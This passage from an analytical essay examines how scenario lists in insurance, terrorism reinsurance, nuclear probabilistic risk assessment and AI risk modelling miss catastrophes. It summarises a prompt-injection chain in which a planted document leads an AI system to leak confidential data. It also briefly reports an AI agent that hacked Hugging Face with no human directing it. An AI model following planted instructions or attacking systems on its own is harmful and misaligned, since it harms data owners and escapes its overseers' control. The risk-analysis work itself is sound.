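Katrina is much weaker evidence that a short list can represent the whole distribution. The sceptical firms were wrong about whether the storm could happen, but one storm cannot show whether to expect another like it in 20 years or in 200. Hurricanes were also a familiar peril, and the scenario only required imagining a large enough one. A fair assessment would also count the events that the list missed. The compulsory events that Lloyd's names for 2026 still include no Thai flood, New Zealand earthquake or pandemic,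 although all three have surprised insurers since Katrina. A syndicate worried about one of them has to use Alternative A or B.

After the storm, Lloyd's said it would introduce two scenarios with losses of up to $100bn. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues discuss what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has happened. Lloyd's did not quite make that mistake, since $100bn exceeded the $83bn that James gave as the cost of all the catastrophes of 2005. But it took Katrina for Lloyd's to raise its largest loss figure, and James wondered whether the new one was conservative enough.

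The largest losses on the compulsory list are well below what modellers consider possible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2026 stress test included a magnitude 9.34 earthquake and a tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, taken from a separate Lloyd's "Extreme Disaster Scenario". Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026) puts the insured loss at $461bn, more than three times that of the Miami storm.

### The Treasury's annual attack

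The US Treasury writes one new terrorism scenario a year. Under a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government shares the largest losses. According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines covered, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. The government pays nothing until the industry's losses reach $200 million, and the programme covers no losses above $100 billion a year.

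An insurer with $500 million in premiums and a $600 million loss would therefore pay the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. Its share would total $200 million and the government's $400 million, before any private reinsurance.

The Treasury conducts an annual "data call" to find out how the losses from a large attack would be divided. In the 2026 form for larger insurers, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call*, the hijacked cargo plane explodes 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, with the force of 10 tons of TNT. The blast hits eleven data centres and an electricity substation. Insurers are to assume total property damage within 100 metres, 50% damage out to 300 metres and 25% out to 500. They are also to assume that 40% of the workers they cover in that area die.

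The malware attack takes down a large cloud provider at the same moment. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, half after 36, three-quarters after three days and all of it after a week, which amounts to about three days of complete outage. Each insurer has to choose the provider whose failure would cost it the most, so it cannot escape the event by avoiding one cloud company. But as with the Lloyd's aviation collision, insurers may report losses from different events. If half choose one provider and half another, their combined losses are more than any single outage of this kind would cost.

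The Treasury tells insurers to leave out ransom payments, legal liability and regulatory fines. It also tells them to assume that any exclusions for critical infrastructure do not apply, which settles a legal question in advance. These instructions make the answers easier to compare, but they remove some of what would make the loss uncertain in a real attack.

Insurers then report their total loss and how it would be split among policyholders, themselves, private reinsurers and the government. The Treasury never asks for a probability. It can work out who would pay without one, but an insurer would need one to set a premium.

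### The same exercise for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. The terrorism data call is cheap, at $4 million to $7 million a year in government outlays, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. (The outlays don't include the insurers' own time, which the Treasury estimates at about 90 hours for each larger insurer.)

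They also argue that the government can reach far more firms than Lloyd's can, comparing the 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 round of Lloyd's scenarios with an estimate of more than 700 participants in the 2017 data call. This comparison overstates the government's reach. Small insurers fill in a separate worksheet without the scenario questions, as in earlier years, according to the Treasury's notice for this year, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). The number of insurers that actually estimate the cost of the attack must therefore be lower than 700.

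*Dark Speculation* describes the proposal more fully. In its design, an agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and sends it to a community of underwriters, who estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with what is known from real events, publishes the story and the new total, and repeats the process. In one sample story, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 riders.

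To help people find countermeasures, Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to contain at least one turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would prevent the disaster. In the subway story, monitoring the AI system could reveal the attacker's request, and security agencies could then watch the laboratories that stock the necessary materials.

The repetition is meant to shrink the last of the three categories in *Dark Speculation*, the catastrophes that nobody has yet imagined. Once a new story describes one of them, underwriters can quantify it. Without such stories, society learns about these catastrophes only when they happen.

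The design separates the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who judge them. A writer who has spent weeks imagining a catastrophe may come to find it likely. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can assign an implausible scenario a frequency close to zero. This should keep alarming scenarios from inflating the total, but it doesn't address omissions, because underwriters judge only the scenarios they receive.

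The terrorism data calls have shown that hundreds of firms can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but not that such a separation works for probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues claim that underwriting discipline makes the least plausible catastrophes less prominent, yet the Treasury's form gives insurers nowhere to record that an attack is implausible. Whether those firms could also produce a useful estimate of an event's frequency is still untested, and this is the harder half of the AI proposal.

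Carpenter and colleagues raise the objection that AI catastrophes might be much larger than a terrorist attack, perhaps global, and might set off one another. They answer that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of many of the kinds of damage involved, whether or not AI caused them. This is a good answer for a cloud outage, which interrupts the same businesses whatever its cause, but it is less convincing for several catastrophes at once, because the total damage could depend on how each one hampers the response to the others.

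They also point out that insuring terrorism seemed hopeless in autumn 2001 and is now a thriving business. But the federal guarantee began in 2002 and the data call only in 2016, so the market's recovery is better evidence for the guarantee than for the scenarios.

Building the list would also be slow. The Treasury has conducted eleven data calls since 2016, and on the same schedule an AI version would take about two decades to produce a list as long as the one at Lloyd's. *Dark Speculation* recommends working on several categories of risk in parallel, which would help, but each additional story takes more of the underwriters' time.

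### What goes unnoticed without speculation

*Dark Speculation* contains a formula for what an analyst misses by relying on observed events and casual attention to the rest. For one type of imagined catastrophe, let λ be its estimated frequency per year, ξ its estimated average loss, and π the share of the risk that the analyst notices anyway. The analyst's error is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

The result is negative whenever π is below 1, because the analyst underestimates the loss. With several types of catastrophe, the errors add up.

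A catastrophe with a frequency of 0.01 a year and a mean loss of $200bn has an average annual loss of $2bn. An analyst who notices a quarter of that loss counts $0.5bn and misses $1.5bn a year. If public discussion of AI risk raised the share noticed to a half, the amount missed would fall to $1bn. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect organised speculation to be most valuable in its early rounds, before other people begin to catch up.

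The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. If every such catastrophe cost exactly $200bn, the standard deviation of the annual loss would be $20bn, but the analyst would estimate it at $10bn.

The formula measures the distance between the underwriters' estimate and the analyst's. That distance equals the analyst's true error only if the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of losses, but they first assume that these mistakes average out to zero, which makes the estimates noisier but not too high or too low on average.

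There are good reasons to doubt this. Hundreds of underwriters reading the same story could all make the same mistake, and averaging their estimates would not remove it. Detailed stories can also bias estimates of probability. In the following table, the underwriters' estimate stays at 0.01 a year while the true value varies.

| True frequency per year | True average annual loss ($bn) | Error of the underwriters' $2bn | Error of the analyst's $0.5bn |
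|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 | 4 too low | 5.5 too low |
| 0.01 | 2 | none | 1.5 too low |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.8 too high | 0.3 too high |

The two errors are equal when the true average is $1.25bn, which corresponds to a frequency of 0.00625, or once in 160 years. Judged by accuracy alone, the case for speculation therefore depends on whether an event that has never happened occurs once in 100 years or less than once in 160, and no underwriter could tell those frequencies apart. Speculation may still be the better policy even if it is less accurate, because holding too little capital is usually worse for an insurer than holding too much.

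*Dark Speculation* also considers underwriters who are too anxious, and concedes that an analyst who never speculates can then be the one who avoids a false alarm. It shows that sceptical underwriters can prevent this, but it assumes that their error about an event's frequency shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows. One would expect the error to grow instead, because people have less experience by which to judge larger catastrophes.

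Katrina shows the danger of too much scepticism. Every syndicate had already received a written scenario of the storm, yet some people in the market still dismissed it. Suppose underwriters gave the $200bn catastrophe a frequency of 0.001 when the truth was 0.01. They would estimate an average loss of $0.2bn a year, which is $1.8bn too low. The gain from speculation, calculated with the formula, would be only $0.15bn a year, so the exercise would seem hardly worth doing even though the underwriters had badly underestimated the risk.

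The model also assumes that people never forget an event once somebody has observed or imagined it, and that they record it in enough detail for anyone to estimate the losses. This assumption failed in Christchurch. Although the city council had imagined liquefaction there, that did not help an insurer relying on AIR's model. Estimates also go out of date, even when people remember the event. Lloyd's is rewriting its cyber scenarios partly because the risks have changed, and an estimate of what terrorists could do with the AI systems of 2023 would be of little use today.

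Unimagined events are the hardest to account for. *Dark Speculation* defines total risk as the sum of the observed, the imagined and the unimagined, but its estimate covers only the first two. Carpenter and colleagues reason that nobody can detect unimagined risk, so it makes no difference to a comparison between an analyst who speculates and one who does not. That is correct for the comparison, but an insurer deciding how much capital to hold needs the total. If unimagined catastrophes added $5bn a year to the example, the true average would be $7bn, and the underwriters' $2bn would be less than a third of it.

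In a footnote, they add that a person who speculates may underestimate what remains unimagined, whereas a naive analyst might assume that it is very large. Speculating could then make people more confident without making them much safer. What remains unimagined also affects the decision about when to stop. In their model, another round of speculation is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its cost, and the benefits depend heavily on what people expect the next unimagined catastrophe to be like. They assume that these expectations are stable, but acknowledge that this may easily prove false.

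## Probabilistic risk assessment and the scenarios it cannot list

*Dark Speculation* leaves unimagined catastrophes out of its estimate. Nuclear engineers have had to address such omissions since the 1970s, when critics asked how anyone could trust a list of reactor accidents that might omit the worst one. The engineers' method, *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The result is a set of triplets like those Kaplan and Garrick used to define risk.

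### From a power cut to a melted core

An *event tree* starts with one initiating event, such as a power cut, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Analysts use *fault trees*, which trace each failure back to its causes, to work out the probabilities for the branches.

In an example with invented numbers, a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years and then needs at least one of two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps. Each generator fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But a single cause, such as a bad batch of fuel, could also stop both, with a probability of 0.001. The fault tree joins the two separate failures at an "and" gate, because both must happen, and then joins that gate and the bad fuel at an "or" gate, because either is enough. The probability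 that backup power fails is therefore about 0.0014.

The event tree has two more branch points. In 10% of cases, outside power does not return before the core overheats, and in 5% of meltdowns, the containment building around the reactor fails.

| Backup power | Outside power returns in time | Containment | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | – | – | 0.09986 | No damage |
| Fails | Yes | – | 0.000126 | No damage |
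| Fails | No | Holds | 0.0000133 | Core melts, little radiation escapes |
| Fails | No | Fails | 0.0000007 | Core melts, large release |

The last two rows add up to one meltdown in about 71,000 years. An analyst who left out the bad fuel would get one in 250,000 years, even with correct arithmetic. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards quickly produces tiny numbers, so one forgotten link between the safeguards can add more risk than everything in the tree.

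*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an extreme case. In the mid-1960s the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, hired a Californian company to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Its estimates ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 quadrillion years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The commission blamed the error on the difficulty of estimating accidents with a common cause, and shelved the report that needed the figures.

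### A frequency for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick's residual category makes any list logically complete, but the analyst still has to estimate its frequency. They proposed doing this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence. The analyst gives each possible frequency a weight, then raises or lowers it according to how well that frequency predicts the evidence. For the residual category, the evidence is always that nothing in it has happened yet, because otherwise the analyst would have added it to the list. If unlisted accidents occur at random, on average λ times a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), so a long record without one greatly reduces the weight given to high frequencies.

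But the record has to be very long to show that unlisted accidents are rare. Suppose that the listed accidents together cause one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and that 500 reactor-years have passed without an unlisted accident. An analyst who began by treating all frequencies of unlisted accidents as equally likely can now be 95% sure that the true frequency is below 3/500, or once in 167 reactor-years. Unlisted accidents could still be up to 120 times as frequent as the listed ones. An analyst who began with confidence that unlisted accidents are rare would get a much lower figure, but mostly because of that initial confidence.

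New technologies have short operating records, which may soon stop applying. Kaplan and Garrick pooled experience from plants that analysts judged to be similar. A company that replaces its AI model every few months would have to argue that accident-free years with the old models are evidence about the new one. Analysts also cannot use an accident-free record to estimate how bad an unlisted accident would be. Without an estimate of the loss, they cannot give the residual category a definite place on an exceedance curve, even if they know its frequency well.

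The bookkeeping is also too generous. When an unlisted accident does happen, the analyst adds it to the list, and the residual category goes back to a perfect record. A fair count would include every accident that was missing from the list on the day it happened. (Statistical estimates of unseen types rely on a similar count, of types that have appeared only once.)

Kaplan and Garrick also argued that incompleteness is no reason to reject reactors, because the risk analysis of any alternative is incomplete too. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject reactors for incompleteness alone. But people have had less time to discover how a new technology can fail, so its residual category is probably larger than an old technology's.

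In 1981 the list of scenarios was part of the definition of "risk", so two teams with different lists for the same reactor would, strictly speaking, have found two different risks. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) changed the definition in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, treating any team's list as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios that does not depend on the method. To stand in for the true set in a calculation, a list should be complete (its classes cover every possible course of events), finite (there are few enough classes to analyse) and disjoint (no event falls into more than one class).

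A related chapter, *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012), explains how to make a list of scenarios complete. The analyst describes the "success scenario", in which everything goes right, and then defines a class of scenarios for the failure of each part. These classes can overlap, since several parts may fail in one accident, but together they leave nothing out. Their weakness is that they are very broad. "Backup power fails" includes failures caused by bad fuel even if nobody has thought of that cause, but an analyst who hasn't will underestimate how often the class occurs.

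Perhaps a list of scenarios can be good enough without being complete. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) found no consensus among specialists on what a comprehensive set of scenarios is. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) proposed calling a set comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty is small enough to settle whether the system is safe. Suppose the safety limit is one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years and the listed accidents add up to one in 20,000. The list is then good enough if all unlisted accidents together add up to less than one in 20,000. Showing this only from a record with no such accidents, with the same starting assumption as before, would take about 60,000 reactor-years.

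### Designing against a few accidents

Before PRA, regulators required designers to show that a reactor could cope with a short list of *design-basis accidents*, originally called "maximum credible accidents". Bartel's examples include a major rupture in the reactor's cooling system, the ejection of a control rod, the stoppage of a major coolant pump and the loss of outside power. A meteor strike was possible but not "credible", so designers could ignore it. Engineers judged which accidents were credible without calculating their probabilities.

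Design-basis accidents are reference scenarios in the sense used here, though very incomplete ones. Robert Budnitz, a reactor safety researcher whom Bartel quotes, points out that a design-basis accident is only the initiating event. What happens next depends on which safeguards work.

A short list of severe events is a reasonable basis for design, because equipment that can handle a huge pipe break can handle many smaller breaks too. But the list misled people about the sources of risk. The large pipe break was the most important accident on it, yet when analysts finally estimated frequencies, they found that large breaks contributed less to the total risk than people had thought, and small leaks more.

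### The Reactor Safety Study

Those estimates came from the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, the first full PRA of nuclear power. More than 50 people worked on it for three years under MIT professor Norman Rasmussen. They studied two reactors and, according to Budnitz, aimed to identify "every single accident sequence that matters". A similar attempt by General Electric, begun in 1953 for the Hanford weapons reactors, gave reason to doubt that they could. General Electric's staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and by 1964 they admitted that they had not succeeded.

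The study was controversial, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they endorsed fault and event trees but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that its margins of error, a factor of five in either direction, were too narrow.

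The committee wrote that a mathematically complete set of trees is "conceptually impossible". Analysts need only show, with reasonable assurance, that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. The committee counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had found one that large since the study came out. Even so, the committee was unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.

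Some committee members thought that operating experience already limited how much the study could have missed. They reasoned that after several hundred reactor-years, early signs of any important unlisted accident should have begun to appear, so the unlisted accidents probably added at most a small multiple of the study's estimate. This argument is better than Kaplan and Garrick's because near misses are more common than disasters, so a short record can contain several. But it only works if people recognise near misses. The committee conceded that any such signs had so far gone unrecognised, except possibly a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

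One member, Frank von Hippel, disagreed. He doubted that anyone could be so confident about the total of many known and unknown accident sequences in a system as complex as a nuclear power plant.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. On 28 March, pumps in the secondary cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open while the control panel showed it as closed. As coolant escaped, the operators ignored temperature alarms and later shut down the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. Part of the core melted.

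The reference list included pump failures and major ruptures, but not the series of failures that turned a small leak into a meltdown at Three Mile Island. The PRA's classes did cover the accident, because the *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small losses of coolant as important. But identifying them had not been enough to change what the NRC worked on. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

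The study listed this class of accident but still got part of the accident wrong. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) note in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling water left out poor control-room instruments, which were the main reason the problem became a meltdown.

At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power and a tsunami flooded the backup generators. The reference list used in American practice included the loss of outside power, but not the loss of the generators as well. PRA did cover this class of accident, since the *Reactor Safety Study* had identified the loss of all alternating current as important in 1975. The NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

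Benjamin and colleagues therefore call Fukushima a known risk. They admit that others would call it an underestimated one, and say that one accident cannot settle the matter. Still, the estimated frequency was probably too low, because in the catastrophe models of the time the largest credible earthquake on that section of the trench was far smaller than the real one. Any analyst who relied on those models would have underestimated the chance of such a flood.

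The 1986 Chernobyl accident was outside the PRA's classes. The operators caused it by taking harmful actions, and Benjamin and colleagues say that risk analyses of the time did not cover such errors.

Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis committee, said 40 years after the study that it had captured every important accident sequence. Benjamin and colleagues count only one of the three accidents as a known risk. The disagreement over Three Mile Island is mostly about how broadly a class of accidents may be defined. The study listed "a small leak, and then emergency cooling fails" but not "operators misread the panel and make the leak worse." The broad description was enough for the NRC to decide what to study, but estimating the frequency correctly required the narrow one.

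### Predicted and observed rates

The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate.

Three accidents are a small sample, but bad luck doesn't explain them very well. If the prediction had been right for all the world's reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4%. Counting Fukushima as one accident also favors the study, because three reactors melted down there. But the study covered two American reactors, so its prediction should not be expected to hold for a Soviet design. The observed rate is also just within the study's margin of error.

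The evidence is much harder to reconcile with Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which concluded that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12. That would mean one core melt in 240,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the chance of three or more worldwide would have been about 1 in 26,000.

Benjamin and colleagues classify two of the three accidents as coming from risks that analysts had missed or underestimated. A fair count would put those two in the residual category, giving it a rate of one accident per 7,500 reactor-years, nearly three times the study's estimate for all the scenarios on its list. Under Kaplan and Garrick's rule, both accidents would now be on the list, and the residual category would again have a record of zero accidents.

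Benjamin and colleagues found similar gaps in spaceflight. NASA analysts had recalculated the risk of earlier space shuttle flights using the shuttle's final PRA, which included the lessons of both fatal accidents. Just before the *Challenger* disaster, the recalculated risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the total initial risk was about ten times the known risk, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no gap, because its designers had already replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor.

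From such cases they derive a margin to add to the risk that a PRA calculates. A system needs no margin if it has completed at least 125 flights or other operating cycles and its risk has levelled off. A system that uses new technology under significant time pressure, in an organisation that gives cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety, needs a margin of about four times the calculated risk. Under extreme pressure, the margin can be up to nine times the calculated risk. If the calculated risk is one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, adding a margin of four times that risk raises it to one in 4,000.

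A rough margin based on evidence is better than an implicit margin of zero. Still, most of the data come from spaceflight, and because the margin is a multiple of the calculated risk, an analyst who leaves scenarios out gets a smaller margin when it should be larger. The rockets' risk also typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed unexpected problems after failures revealed them. Society cannot rely on that process for pandemics or reactor meltdowns, because it would have to go through dozens of them.

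### How regulators treat the gaps

The NRC's current guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), divides what a PRA leaves out into known and unknown gaps, and does not estimate the risk from the unknown ones. A known gap might be the lack of a PRA for earthquakes or for accidents during shutdown. For known gaps, the operator either extends the PRA or does a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing part could not add much to the risk.

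A bounding analysis can only cover gaps that someone has recognised. Drouin and colleagues leave unrecognised gaps to other methods, such as safety margins. Since 1995, the NRC's policy has been to use PRA alongside its older approach, which includes "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including aviation and finance, and found that all of them likewise combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks.

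Layers of protection can work against accidents nobody has listed, if those accidents have to get through the same layers. A containment building holds back radiation whether the core melted because of bad fuel, a stuck valve or a cause no analyst has thought of. At Three Mile Island the public received no significant dose of radiation, even though the risk calculation had left out the main cause of the meltdown. At Fukushima the layers were less independent than they looked, and one flood disabled the backup generators together.

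## Applying probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Reactor analysts know what each part of a reactor does and often how frequently it fails, but nobody has a comparable description of a large AI model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that fault trees and similar hardware methods suit parts that fail at random, whereas software fails systematically because of its design. Two copies of an AI model therefore provide much less redundancy than two diesel generators, since an input that makes one copy fail will usually make the other fail too. Khlaaf adds that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its risks to be assessed unless the assessor first specifies the conditions in which it will operate.

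For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They agree that classical PRA fits AI poorly without significant adaptation, and they find no consensus on what the state of the art is. The lack of consensus is a problem for developers because the European Union's code of practice asks them for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

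A team at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and the research organisation SaferAI have each adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The Center's team searches the whole range of hazards but estimates each one roughly, while SaferAI picks a few scenarios and estimates them in detail.

### Searching for hazards everywhere

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead of a list of feared disasters. They sort its characteristics, or "aspects", into four categories:

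- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning what the system can reach or use, such as the internet
- impact domains, where the harm would occur, such as people's health or an ecosystem

To generate hazards, the assessor imagines each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged. For example, the assessor might ask what new harm would become possible if only the system's planning improved. The assessor considers success as well as failure, because a system can do harm by performing a dangerous task well, performing a useful task badly, or skilfully carrying out an unsafe plan. In deeper assessments, the assessor also examines pairs of aspects, since knowledge of computer security, for example, may be harmless until the system also has access to a company's network.

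The next step is to trace a chain of events from each hazard to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its database. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later the system retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. An assessor can find this chain by working forwards from the system's ability to store documents, as in an event tree, or backwards from the leak, as in a fault tree.

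Each scenario then gets a band for severity and a band for likelihood. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for money and other kinds of harm. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. To choose one, the assessor can multiply the chance that the capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A grid converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

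| Chance during the period assessed | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Wide bands accurately reflect how little anyone knows, but the risk levels can't be added together. A 1-in-10 chance of 700 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of 500 million deaths are both level 7, although the expected number of deaths is 70 in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

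The method's overall result is the highest level that any scenario reached. Suppose an assessor finds a hundred scenarios, each with a 1-in-500 chance of killing 1,000 people. Their combined expected toll is 200 deaths, but the overall result is level 5, the same as for one of them alone. A single scenario with a 1-in-5 chance of killing 1,000 people has the same expected toll but gets level 7. Wisakanto and colleagues report the maximum so that minor risks do not dilute the worst one. A separate table counts the scenarios in each cell of the grid, but a reader who looks only at the overall result will miss a danger made up of many smaller ones.

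In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out SaferAI's approach, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that this broad search produces a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". Even 50 aspects would make 1,225 pairs, and each pair could produce several scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues offer shallower versions of the assessment for people with less time. They also argue that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful for governing risk than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good defence of the method as a way to find dangers, but it is less convincing for estimating total risk, because an analyst would have to combine a very large number of scenarios, each with a probability known only to within a factor of ten.

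### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI published its method in December 2025, along with an application to cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The application models people who use AI to attack others, not malfunctions of the AI itself. This avoids part of Khlaaf's objection, because there are some records, though patchy, of how often human attackers try and succeed. The method has six steps, illustrated below with invented numbers.

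1. **Choose the scenarios.** In this one, criminal gangs hold small companies to ransom.
2. **Break each scenario into four factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each necessary step, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Suppose there are 200 gangs making 80 attempts each, with five steps that each succeed half the time, and that a successful attack does $1 million of damage.
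3. **Estimate the baseline, meaning the harm without useful AI.** The gangs make 16,000 attempts a year and 1 in 32 succeeds, so the damage is $500 million.
4. **Choose indicators of what an AI system can do.** Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. **Estimate the "uplift", the change that AI makes to each factor.** Experts consider a benchmark task, suppose that it is the hardest one the AI can solve, and estimate how likely a gang using that AI would be to complete a given step.
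6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together.

If AI raised each of the eight numbers in the example by a fifth, yearly damage would rise to 4.3 times the baseline, or $2.15 billion. Errors compound in the same way, so experts who are slightly too pessimistic about every factor will be far too pessimistic about the total.

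The calculation also makes no allowance for routes to success that nobody has listed. Models of this type normally include a "leak" term for them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI's source lists give 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type. This matches the product of five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure, and seven kinds of attack. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, Murray and colleagues cut the 560 combinations to nine scenarios by filtering for historical prevalence, realism and expected uplift from AI, and by removing duplicates. In the table, level 1 attackers are hobbyists, and level 5 stands for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

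| Scenario | Attacker's level | Target | Method | Estimated effect of the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing | 1 | Organisations with money or data | Deceptive messages and faked business emails | Harm rises, by the largest factor of the nine |
| 2. Data breach | 2 | Organisations with money or data | Bought passwords, then theft and extortion | Harm rises |
| 3. Selling access to networks | 2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and password-stealing software | Harm rises |
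| 4. Denial of service | 3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic | Harm rises |
| 5. Ransomware, small firms | 3 | Small firms with money or data | Exploiting internet-facing software, then locking and stealing data | Harm rises |
| 6. Ransomware, large firms | 3 | Large firms with money or data | As in scenario 5 | Harm falls |
| 7. Sabotage, small facility | 4 | Infrastructure such as energy or water | Moving from office computers to industrial controls | Harm rises |
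| 8. Sabotage, large facility | 4 | Infrastructure such as energy or water | As in scenario 7 | Harm rises |
| 9. Espionage | 5 | Targets of interest to states, such as defence | Malware that keeps changing its code, and data theft | Harm falls |

The list has obvious gaps. Murray and colleagues included transport and emergency services as a category of targets, but no scenario uses it. The most capable attackers appear only in espionage scenarios, so the list has no top-priority state operation to sabotage another country's power grid.

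Each filter can remove part of the tail. Filtering by historical prevalence disfavours events that have not happened yet. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues admit this bias and give AI agents attacking self-driving cars with "AI worms" as an example of what they might miss. They argue that new kinds of attack would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. But even if few attacks are of a new kind, those few could still cause a large share of the losses. The 12 months are almost over, and a kind of attacker missing from the list has already appeared. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker directing it.

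The realism filter removes attackers who lack the skill for a target, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Yet one of the main fears about AI is that it will give unskilled people the abilities of skilled ones. The method is also hard to apply to these cases. If no novice has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline is zero, and the effect of AI can't be expressed as a multiple of it. Murray and colleagues use much the same example and say it calls for a different kind of modelling.

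Filtering by expected uplift makes sense if the question is how much harm AI adds. But the resulting list cannot represent cyber risk as a whole, because it leaves out severe attacks that AI hardly changes. The filter also relies on a guess made before any modelling. That guess was wrong for two scenarios, which passed the filter but later showed no uplift. If the filter wrongly excluded a scenario, no later step would reveal the mistake.

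Removing duplicates is the least harmful of the filters, but it can still remove a severe scenario, because two attacks that look alike can have very different worst cases. Ransomware might get into a small law firm and a small software supplier in the same way, but only the supplier could pass it on to thousands of customers. And if one scenario replaces five similar ones, its frequency has to be raised to cover all five.

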